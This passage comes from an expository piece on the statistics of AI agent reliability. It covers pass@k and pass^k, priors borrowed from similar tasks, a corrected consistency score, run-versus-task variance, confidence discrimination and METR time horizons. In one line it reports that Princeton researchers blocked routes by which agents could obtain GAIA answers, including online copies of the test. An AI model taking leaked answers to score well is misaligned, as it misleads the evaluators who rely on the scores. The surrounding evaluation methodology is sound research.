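Results on similar tasks can supply a prior. In the framework of Milletarì and Kundu, runs belong to tasks, and tasks belong to scenarios such as retail or banking support. Each task has its own p, drawn from a distribution shared by all tasks in the scenario. Observed success rates differ between tasks partly because p differs and partly because a limited number of runs adds noise:

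variance of observed rates = τ² + average of p(1 − p)/n

Here τ² is the variance of p itself across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu use this split to calculate the uncertainty of averages over tasks, but it also indicates how much weight a task's own rate deserves. *PEBS* (2026), which concerns differences between human raters, gives the classical formula:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

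V is the sampling variance of the task's own rate. With many runs, V is small and the estimate stays close to that rate. If the prior is a Beta distribution that counts as much as k runs (k = a + b), the weight w becomes n/(n + k). For example, if the average rate is 70% and k is 5, one success in five runs gives an estimate of 45%, while ten successes in 50 runs, which is also a 20% rate, give about 25%. *DIAG* (2026) uses this Beta version to score mathematics topics when generating training data.

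The value of k should be estimated from the data. Podivilov and colleagues ran 32 coding tasks five times each, with an average success rate of 72.5%. The variance of the 32 observed rates was 0.100. Noise accounts for about 0.026 of this, which leaves 0.074 for τ². A Beta distribution with that mean and variance carries only as much weight as 1.7 runs. With it, the estimated success probability of a task is 93% after five successes in five runs and 18% after none. The tasks differed so much that results on the other tasks add little to the estimate for any one task.

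Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found even larger differences. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. With the more detailed prompt, on average 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. The Beta distribution they fitted for GPT-4.1 has a = 0.17 and b = 0.11. Its mean is about 60%, but few problems are near that figure because the distribution is concentrated close to 0 and 1. A single success raises the estimate of a problem's success probability to about 91%, and a single failure lowers it to about 13%. A tester who assumed that most problems were near the average, and gave that average the weight of five runs, would estimate only 67% after one success. Zhou and colleagues caution that the fit is sensitive when a and b are so small.

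Borrowing information from other tasks improves the estimate most for typical tasks and can make it worse for unusual ones. The table below shows the root-mean-square error with five runs, an average success rate of 70% and a prior given the same weight as five runs.

| True p of the task | Error using only its own runs | Error after borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 20% | 18 points | 27 points |
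| 99% | 4 points | 15 points |

*Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which estimates how reliably an agent's stored skills work, describes the same trade-off. The blended estimate varies less, but its bias can outweigh this advantage when p is near 0 or 1 and the prior does not fit.

The method assumes that nothing known in advance sets the task apart from the others. A tester who knows that it is much longer, uses a rare programming language or contains a trap has reason to doubt this. For example, Gemini 4 Argon got the banking task with three partners wrong in the same way all eight times, so pulling the task's estimate up towards the model's 38.5% average would probably overstate its chance of success. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reduce this error by borrowing only within a field, for instance between Python and C++ programming but not between law and programming. Reporting c and n for the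 task itself alongside the blended estimate lets readers see how much of the estimate is borrowed.

### What the calculations take for granted

All these methods assume that runs are independent. Runs are not independent if an agent remembers earlier attempts, or if a provider stores a response and returns it for every identical request, in which case 100 requests amount to one run. Zhou and colleagues checked their data for dependence. Success rates differed by at most 1.4 points between the five numbered runs, and on mixed problems, runs with neighbouring numbers agreed no more often than other runs did. But the numbers were only labels within a batch of requests, so these checks could not reveal a change over the hours the batch took. They also could not reveal a stored response returned every time.

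Even weak dependence between runs can make a long series much less informative. If any two runs have a correlation of 0.05, then 100 runs estimate p only as precisely as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 17, independent runs. Such a correlation could arise if p varied from day to day, for example because web pages or server load changed, and the tester did all the runs on one afternoon. Spreading the runs over several days reduces the problem.

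The model also has to stay the same. If an update lowers p from 90% to 60% halfway through 100 runs, the measured success rate will be about 75%, which is not the success rate of either version. Such changes are hard to detect on a single task. A tester needs about 200 runs before the update and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. On 104 banking support tasks, Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after further training, with up to 40 runs per task. The success rate changed on 97 tasks, but the 95% interval for the change excluded zero on only 46. Some of those 46 changes may also be noise, because the comparison used the textbook interval and chance alone would be expected to produce about five such results even if the training had changed nothing.

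More runs do not remove grading errors. If a grader accepts half of all wrong answers, 59 accepted results in a row show only that p is at least 90%, not 95%. Automatic tests can make mistakes too. Zhou and colleagues submitted the programs to LeetCode, a website that checks solutions to programming problems, and note that its tests may accept a faulty program. A program close to the time limit may also pass on one submission and fail on the next. By checking a sample of verdicts by hand, a tester can estimate the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts (A) and the share of right answers that it rejects (R). If the measured success rate is m, the corrected rate is

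(m − A) / (1 − A − R)

If m is 80%, A is 10% and R is 5%, the corrected rate is about 82%. The sample of verdicts adds its own uncertainty, so the interval for p should be wider than the formulas above give.

Finally, the prompt and the files, tools and standing instructions that accompany it have to match those used in practice. Software engineers call the mix of requests that a system receives its operational profile, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weight their results by it. If people word a task in different ways, a tester can draw a new wording at random from real requests for each run. The intervals above then apply to the average success probability over those wordings. Running five wordings 20 times each produces 100 results but samples only five wordings, so the ordinary interval for 100 runs would be too narrow.

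## What does an average over many tasks hide?

Most published test results are averages over many tasks, and the same average can come from very different success probabilities on individual tasks. For example, two models, Steady and Variable, could both score 60%. Steady always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, while Variable has a success probability of 0.6 on every task.

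| Runs per task | Steady: solved at least once | Steady: solved every time | Variable: solved at least once | Variable: solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |

A company that wants to hand over work without checking it would prefer Steady, once it knows which tasks Steady can do, while someone who can try several times and recognise a correct result would prefer Variable. Running each task once doesn't reveal this difference, because both models score about 60%.

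### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Researchers measure these two properties with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent, then for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a whole test, pass@k and pass^k are each averaged over the tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success probability, p. When k is 2, they add up to 2p, as Faghih and colleagues point out. So if two models have the same average success probability, the one that scores higher on pass@2 scores lower on pass^2 by the same amount.

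The older measure, pass@k, comes from research on programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from many attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and made it standard. They used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts. If p had been 0.288 on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so p must have been close to zero on many of the problems Codex failed to solve.

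With a large k, pass@k is a poor measure of dependability. On three of the problems, Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Over 100 attempts, at least one success is practically certain on the first two and 39% likely on the third. A large k also favours varied answers, which a higher temperature produces. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100.

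*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company can't let an agent issue several refunds and keep the correct one. Agents helped simulated customers return goods or change flights, and a program checked whether the final database matched the only correct outcome. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. That is between the 61% that a model like Steady would have scored on pass^8 and the roughly 2% that a model like Variable would have scored. Some of the inconsistency may have come from the simulated customers, because a language model wrote new messages for them in every run.

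### Estimating both measures from recorded runs

Suppose a model succeeds in c of n runs on a task, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The standard estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The ratio C(c, k)/C(n, k) is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The probability that all k runs in a group succeed is p^k, so the share is also p^k on average. Pass@k is estimated in the same way, as one minus the share of groups in which every run failed.

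Putting the observed success rate straight into p^k overestimates pass^k on average. If four of five runs succeed, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain no failure, so the standard estimate of pass^3 is 0.40, while the shortcut gives 0.8³, or 0.51. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the shortcut amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count the same success two or three times as if it were new evidence. When the true success rate is 0.8, the true pass^3 is 0.512. Over many sets of five runs, the standard estimate averages 0.512 and the shortcut 0.585.

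The corresponding shortcut underestimates pass@k. With one success in five runs and k = 3, it gives 0.49 instead of 0.60. Chen and colleagues found that some underestimation remains even when the number of runs is more than five times k.

An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. With five runs, the estimate of pass^5 for one task can only be 0 or 1. If p is 0.8, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.47 with five runs and 0.19 with 20. The formulas require at least k runs, so five runs give no direct estimate of pass^20.

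To find pass^k for a whole test, the tester has to estimate it for each task separately and then average the results. Raising the overall average to the power k treats every model as if it were Variable, which would give Steady a pass^5 of 8% instead of 60%.

### Near ties in real tests

Two agents with nearly the same average can differ considerably in how many tasks they solve on every run. *BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) tested coding agents on repairing 101 real faults in Microsoft's business software, with five runs per fault. The models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

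| Agent framework and model | Test version | Average success rate | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.2.2 | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.2.0 | 59.8% | 38.6% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1.0 | 58.4% | 38.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1.0 | 57.4% | 31.7% |

GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were one point apart on average, but GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 50 faults every time and Opus 39, on slightly different versions of the test. Opus was also run in two frameworks on the same version. Its averages were again one point apart, but it repaired 39 faults every time with Copilot and 32 with Claude Code. Sun and Hansen give no margin of error for pass^5, and a gap of seven tasks could be partly chance. With such averages, Variable would reach a pass^5 of only 6% to 8%, and Steady 57% to 61%. GPT-5.2-Codex was much closer to Steady,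 Opus with Copilot only somewhat closer, and Opus with Claude Code about halfway between.

Sun and Hansen leave out pass@k because engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than about whether one of many retries succeeds. That is sensible for their setting, but reporting pass@k alongside pass^k can show what has changed when an average rises. Milletarì and Kundu found that further training raised Qwen-3.8-27B's average success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the kind of business. Its pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

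Faghih and colleagues looked for near ties systematically, using different wordings of each question instead of repeated runs. They found 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. In 53% of these pairs there was a reversal, meaning that one model more often answered at least one of five wordings correctly and the other more often answered all five correctly. This percentage overstates the importance of reversals, because many of the gaps were small, and with only two wordings and exactly equal averages, a reversal is certain unless the models tie on both measures. In 11 pairs, both gaps were larger than two points. The largest reversal was between two small, older models from Meta on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of LLaMA-3.1 8B at answering all five wordings correctly and 9.3 points behind at answering at least one correctly.

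### Outcome consistency and its correction

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency for one task as (2p − 1)², which is twice the probability that two runs agree, minus one. They estimate it by replacing p with the observed success rate r. Steady scores 1 and Variable scores 0.04.

The team had to correct the formula in 2026. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the project, explains that the original version divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at the observed success rate, and subtracted the result from one:

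score = 1 − s² / (r(1 − r))

Here s² is the sample variance, which includes a factor of n/(n − 1) so that it estimates the variance of a wider population. When each result is either a success or a failure, s² equals r(1 − r) × n/(n − 1). With five runs, the ratio is therefore 1.25 for every mixed task, and the score is −0.25, which the software then raised to zero.

| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
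|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The original score, averaged over tasks, was the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. The team attributes this mistake to the factor n/(n − 1), but removing that factor alone would have made the ratio exactly 1 and left every task with mixed results at zero. The corrected version also divides by 0.25, the largest variance a success-or-failure task can have, so a task with success rate r scores 1 − r(1 − r)/0.25, which equals (2r − 1)².

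A model that fails every task every time still gets a perfect corrected score of 1. On the Princeton leaderboard, an agent that solved only 16.7% of its tasks has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent that solved 71.1%. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from ability, so it is of little use without the success rate.

A second problem is that the score is too high when there are few runs. Its average value is

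(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n

For a task with p = 0.5, the true consistency is 0, but the average score is 0.33 with three runs, 0.2 with five and 0.05 with 20. A model tested with three runs per task therefore looks more consistent than the same model tested with 20. The Princeton team defends its choice by saying that it wants to describe the runs it observed, and for that purpose the score is correct. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know about future runs, and can remove the bias with

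(n(2r − 1)² − 1) / (n − 1)

The unbiased formula can give a negative value for a single task, but it is right on average. The choice of formula changes the result for the five runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 coding tasks described earlier. The original formula gives 0.50, the corrected one 0.59, and the unbiased one 0.49.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

If someone picks a task at random and runs the model on it once, the result is uncertain for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and the same task can turn out differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard result, the law of total variance. If P is the average of p over all tasks, then

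P(1 − P) = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)

The last term is the variation between runs. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for both Steady and Variable, but it lies entirely between tasks for Steady and entirely between runs for Variable. A single run per task gives only the total, which depends only on the average score.

Real models vary both between tasks and between runs of the same task. In the GLM-5.1 experiment, about 37% of the variance was between tasks and 63% was between runs. The distribution that Zhou and colleagues fitted to GPT-4.1's results on programming problems implies about 78% between tasks and 22% between runs.

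In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions, time limit, model size and other settings of an agent that worked on scientific problems. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration, and the rest came from changing it. The figure does not measure how much the tasks differed from one another.

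Testers should estimate the variation between runs from the results on individual tasks. Many instead repeat the whole test a few times and calculate the variance of the total scores, which wastes most of the information. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer. Both methods were right on average, but the variance of the estimate from the five totals was about 500 times that of the estimate from the individual questions.

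### More runs or more tasks?

The split determines what a tester gains from extra runs. Suppose a test has M tasks drawn at random from a larger population, with n runs on each. With τ² again standing for the variance of p between tasks, and W for the average of p(1 − p), the variance of the average score is

(τ² + W/n) / M

Extra runs reduce only W/n, while extra tasks reduce both parts. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that τ² is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The formula then gives these standard errors:

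| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

If adding new tasks takes no extra effort, one run on each of many tasks gives the most precise average. Even 100 runs on each of 20 tasks give a less precise average than one run on each of 100 tasks. A tester who treats repeated runs as new tasks will badly overstate the precision. In one simulated sample of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 2.5 points this way, but the correct figure was 7.3.

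Someone has to write each task and a reliable way of grading it. If a new task costs as much as R runs, the best number of runs per task is about √(R × W/τ²). In the simulated example, this is ten when a new task costs as much as 50 runs.

Adding runs is also the right choice when the tasks are fixed. A firm that wants to automate the same 30 monthly reports doesn't need to generalize to other tasks, so the term τ² drops out, and enough runs can make the error in the average as small as the firm likes. If the firm needs to know which reports it can leave to the model, it needs enough runs on each one to get a useful interval.

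Repeated runs also help when comparing two models on the same tasks. The same tasks tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out when the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs was usually the larger part of what remained. On the 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote, a difference between two models typically has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the tester ignores that the problems are the same. Comparing problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps less at low temperatures. On a test of predicting what short programs do, variation between runs was larger than variation between tasks at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

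### What one run per task cannot establish

One run per task can give an excellent estimate of the average on a fixed set of tasks, but it gives no way to know that the estimate is excellent. Cheng, Du and colleagues proved this in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (September 2026). They consider an evaluator who wants the average of 4,400 results, five from each of 880 programming tasks, but pays for only one randomly chosen run per task. If the five runs on each task always agree, as they would for Steady, the 880 results give exactly the right average.

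The proof compares two situations that an evaluator who sees one random run per task can't tell apart. In the first, all five results on a task agree, and each task has a 40% chance of being one that the model always solves. In the second, every task has exactly two successes among its five results. In both, the evaluator sees 880 independent draws, each with a 40% chance of success. The true average in the first situation is the share of successes the evaluator observes, perhaps 41.5%, while in the second it is exactly 40%. A valid 95% interval has to contain both numbers at least 90% of the time, so it usually can't be narrower than the gap between them.

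This gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, M. For large tests with five planned runs, the average width of the interval must be at least about 0.29/√M, or one percentage point for 880 tasks, even though the estimate has no error when the runs agree. Intervals in common use are wider, and the textbook formula gives a width of about 6.5 points for 880 results with 40% successes.

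The theorem concerns the average on a fixed set of tasks. If the 880 tasks are a random sample and the evaluator wants the average over the population they came from, one run per task is enough for an ordinary confidence interval, because P(1 − P) already includes the variation between tasks and between runs. The evaluator still can't tell from those runs whether the model resembles Steady or Variable.

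Repeating some of the tasks lets the evaluator see whether the runs agree. If they always do, repeating a fixed share of the tasks makes the interval's width shrink in proportion to 1/M instead of 1/√M. Cheng and colleagues tested this with recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. They took one result from each of 880 tasks and a second from 220 of them, then compared the resulting interval with one based on 1,100 results picked at random from all 4,400. The intervals from the partly repeated design were narrower on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. With only 15 repeated tasks, they were narrower for nine of the 16. In a separate comparison on agent tasks, where each planned run could contain up to two attempts, the method gave narrower intervals in only six of 144 conditions.

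## Are newer models more consistent, and are longer tasks less so?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran every task five times with each of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which agents browse the web, read files and reason over several steps to answer a question, and 26 from the simulated airline service in τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

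Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, but reliability improved much more slowly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability here is the average of three scores: consistency in outcomes, the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses; robustness, or how well accuracy holds up under technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions; and predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

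Princeton's online tracker lists the separate scores. In late November 2026, the 15 agents fell into three groups by accuracy:

| Accuracy | Agents | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| 44% to 71% | 8 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.74 |
| 17% to 28% | 3 | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.59 |

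The four most accurate agents also had the most consistent outcomes. After a correction for the small number of runs, two runs of the same task by these agents disagree an estimated 10% of the time, compared with about 20% for the middle group. That is a larger improvement than the phrase "small gains in reliability" suggests. The overall score rises less, partly because it includes robustness, which was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent and had little room to rise.

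Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and therefore varies more between runs. Another explanation is that weak models fail consistently, as in the bottom row of the table. The agents also tended to use the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

Two details of the experiment make comparisons between old and new models uncertain. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but reasoning models ran at their providers' default settings. If sampling adds variation, this put the newer models at a disadvantage, since many of them are reasoning models. The τ-bench consistency score also covers only 26 airline tasks, so a single task that changes from mixed to steady results can move it by almost 0.04.

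For the final version, the team also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from copies of the test online. A missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel file, which could inflate their consistency scores. The corrected figures are therefore a better guide than the preprint's.

### Can models tell when they have failed?

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could identify its own bad runs. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

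An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which results to check. Recent models have become better calibrated without a matching improvement in discrimination. The most accurate agent on the tracker solved 80% of its tasks and had a discrimination score of only 0.54.

On GAIA, most agents could raise their accuracy somewhat by withholding their least confident answers. On τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident, and for most of them, sorting answers by confidence worked no better than sorting at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Even so, discrimination on τ-bench has generally improved in newer models, while on GAIA it has stagnated or worsened.

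More elaborate ways of estimating confidence include training a separate model to predict failures and reading the model's internal calculations. The researchers used the agents' own ratings because most people who use these models through a provider can't access the models' internals and have no labelled results to train on.

### Does enough ability make a model consistent?

Consistency is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with equal accuracy can behave very differently, as Steady and Variable did. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would automatically be consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from that point.

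The objection does apply before a model reaches perfect accuracy. If a model's average success rate is P, two runs can disagree on at most a fraction 2P(1 − P) of the tasks. This is 50% when P is 0.5, 32% at 0.8, 9.5% at 0.95 and 2% at 0.99. Rising accuracy must therefore eventually reduce inconsistency, but a model that solves 80% of its tasks can still be very unpredictable. Developers also move to harder tests as models improve, which brings average success rates back into the range where runs can disagree most.

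A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that explores several routes may cope better with obstacles. The researchers reply that users can weight each score to suit their purpose. The objection applies mostly to variation in steps and wording, since few users would want a task to succeed on one run and fail on the next.

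The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited to two tests and one agent design for each, and they plan to add widely used programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Opus 4.5's results differed between two frameworks in the Microsoft software test, which suggests that the choice of design can matter.

The tracker also doesn't include the leading models at the end of 2026, whose results on consistency are mixed. GPT-6 Astra was much steadier than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at repairing computer games, but Claude Fable 5.1 failed at least once on about half the Terminal-Bench tasks it had originally passed.

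### How errors add up over a long task

GAIA's tasks have three levels of difficulty, from simple lookups to problems that need several tools. As difficulty increased, outcome consistency fell for some of the Princeton agents and rose for others. A simple model of long tasks explains how both can happen.

Suppose a task has s steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability q. The whole task then succeeds with probability

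p = q^s

If steps succeed or fail independently, an agent with a 90% success rate on each step completes ten steps without a failure 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With a 99% success rate, it completes a hundred steps 37% of the time. To complete a hundred steps 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% on each.

An agent that repairs its mistakes succeeds more often. If it repairs half of its errors in the ten-step task, its effective success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, and it completes the whole task 60% of the time. If it repairs four in five, it completes the whole task 82% of the time.

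Adding steps always lowers the success probability, but agreement between runs falls and then rises. With q at 0.9, a one-step task has an outcome consistency of 0.64. Consistency drops almost to zero at six or seven steps, where the agent succeeds about half the time, and rises to 0.84 at 30 steps, where it fails 96% of the time. Lengthening a task therefore makes the outcome less predictable for a model that usually succeeds at the short version, and more predictable for one that already fails most of the time.

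The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to time in 2025. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by how long a person would need. This is called a constant hazard rate, and it works like radioactive decay. If T₅₀ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, the success probability for a task of length t is

p(t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

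Solving for t gives the length that the agent completes with any chosen probability p:

t = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

The task length for 80% success is 0.32 of T₅₀, the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. For 99% success, it is only 0.014 of T₅₀, so an agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of under two minutes.

### What measured time horizons show

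METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures these lengths directly in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the agent six times on each. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating success to the logarithm of task length, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

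*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's time horizons for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was 0.18 of the 50% horizon, well below the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. For OpenAI's earlier o3, the ratio was 0.22 (20 minutes to 92 minutes). The table shows how far the two curves for GPT-5 differ at higher success probabilities. The last column extends a METR-style curve through the two measured points.

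| Success probability | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

The bottom rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks or a different method could change the result greatly. It expects horizons at high success levels to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have followed very similar trends.

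A mixture of easy and hard tasks of the same length would produce a ratio below 0.32. If each task has its own constant hazard, a model fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short and still completes many of the easy ones when they are long, so the average success curve falls faster at first and more slowly later. At four times GPT-5's 50% horizon, a single constant hazard predicts a success rate of 6%, and the METR-style curve gives 24%.

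METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ in how reliably a model completes them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed outcomes on the rest. If length alone determined its chances, six runs would all have the same outcome on at most about 7% of these tasks. A two-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model will complete any particular two-hour task.

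In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. If its success rate fell with task length along a curve shaped like GPT-5's, those horizons would be 4.9 hours and about six minutes.

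This growth in horizons implies higher success rates on tasks of a fixed length. GPT-5 would complete a two-hour task about half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete it 95% of the time under a constant hazard, or 89% of the time if its success curve had the same shape as GPT-5's. Both numbers are only illustrations, because the 27-hour horizon comes from different tasks.

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and attributed its growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. This seems to conflict with the Princeton finding because the two groups use "reliability" differently. Kwa and colleagues mean that agents make fewer uncorrected errors within a run, while Rabanser and colleagues combine agreement between runs with robustness and confidence ratings. An agent can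 make far fewer uncorrected errors and still judge poorly whether its results are correct.

Estimates of the longest horizons are very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The estimates also depend on the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported in a March post that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

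The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and the human times come from people new to the project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a November test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability, met the group's standard for an employee.

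### Do failures build up faster than independent errors would?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested the effect of task length on ten openly available models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and ran each task three times per model with each of two agent designs. The results below are for the simpler design. Partial credit is a score from 0 to 1 for the parts of a task that an agent completed.

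| Time a person would need | Average success rate | Partial credit, programming | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Task length mattered a great deal in programming but hardly at all in document processing, partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The experiment also limited the number of steps in each run and the amount of text the model could read, so some failures on long tasks may have been caused by those limits.

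Khanal and colleagues conclude that as tasks get longer, success rates fall faster than they would if errors were independent. They treat tasks in the second group as twice as long as the short tasks in the first, and tasks in the third as four times as long. If errors were independent, the success rate would be the short-task rate squared in the second group and raised to the fourth power in the third. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, which predicts 33% in the third group, but it solved only 22%.

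Their full results don't support this. Six of the ten models did worse than predicted in the second group, one of them by a fraction of a point, but eight did better than predicted in the third. The multipliers are also too small if length is measured by how long a person takes, since every task in the third group takes a person at least six times as long as any in the first. With a factor of six, all ten models did better in the third group than a constant hazard predicts. This agrees with METR's finding that agents succeed on long tasks more often than a single constant hazard predicts.

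A further problem with Khanal and colleagues' explanation is that positively correlated errors wouldn't make success fall faster than under a constant hazard. An agent that has gone wrong may tend to stay wrong, as they argue, but if every step must succeed, the first uncorrected error already spoils the task. At the same average error rate per step, correlation makes success more likely, because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs. Ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, all succeed 35% of the time, whereas ten perfectly correlated steps would all succeed 90% of the time. For success to fall faster than under a constant hazard, the error rate has to rise as the run goes on, perhaps because the model loses track of a growing record of its own work.

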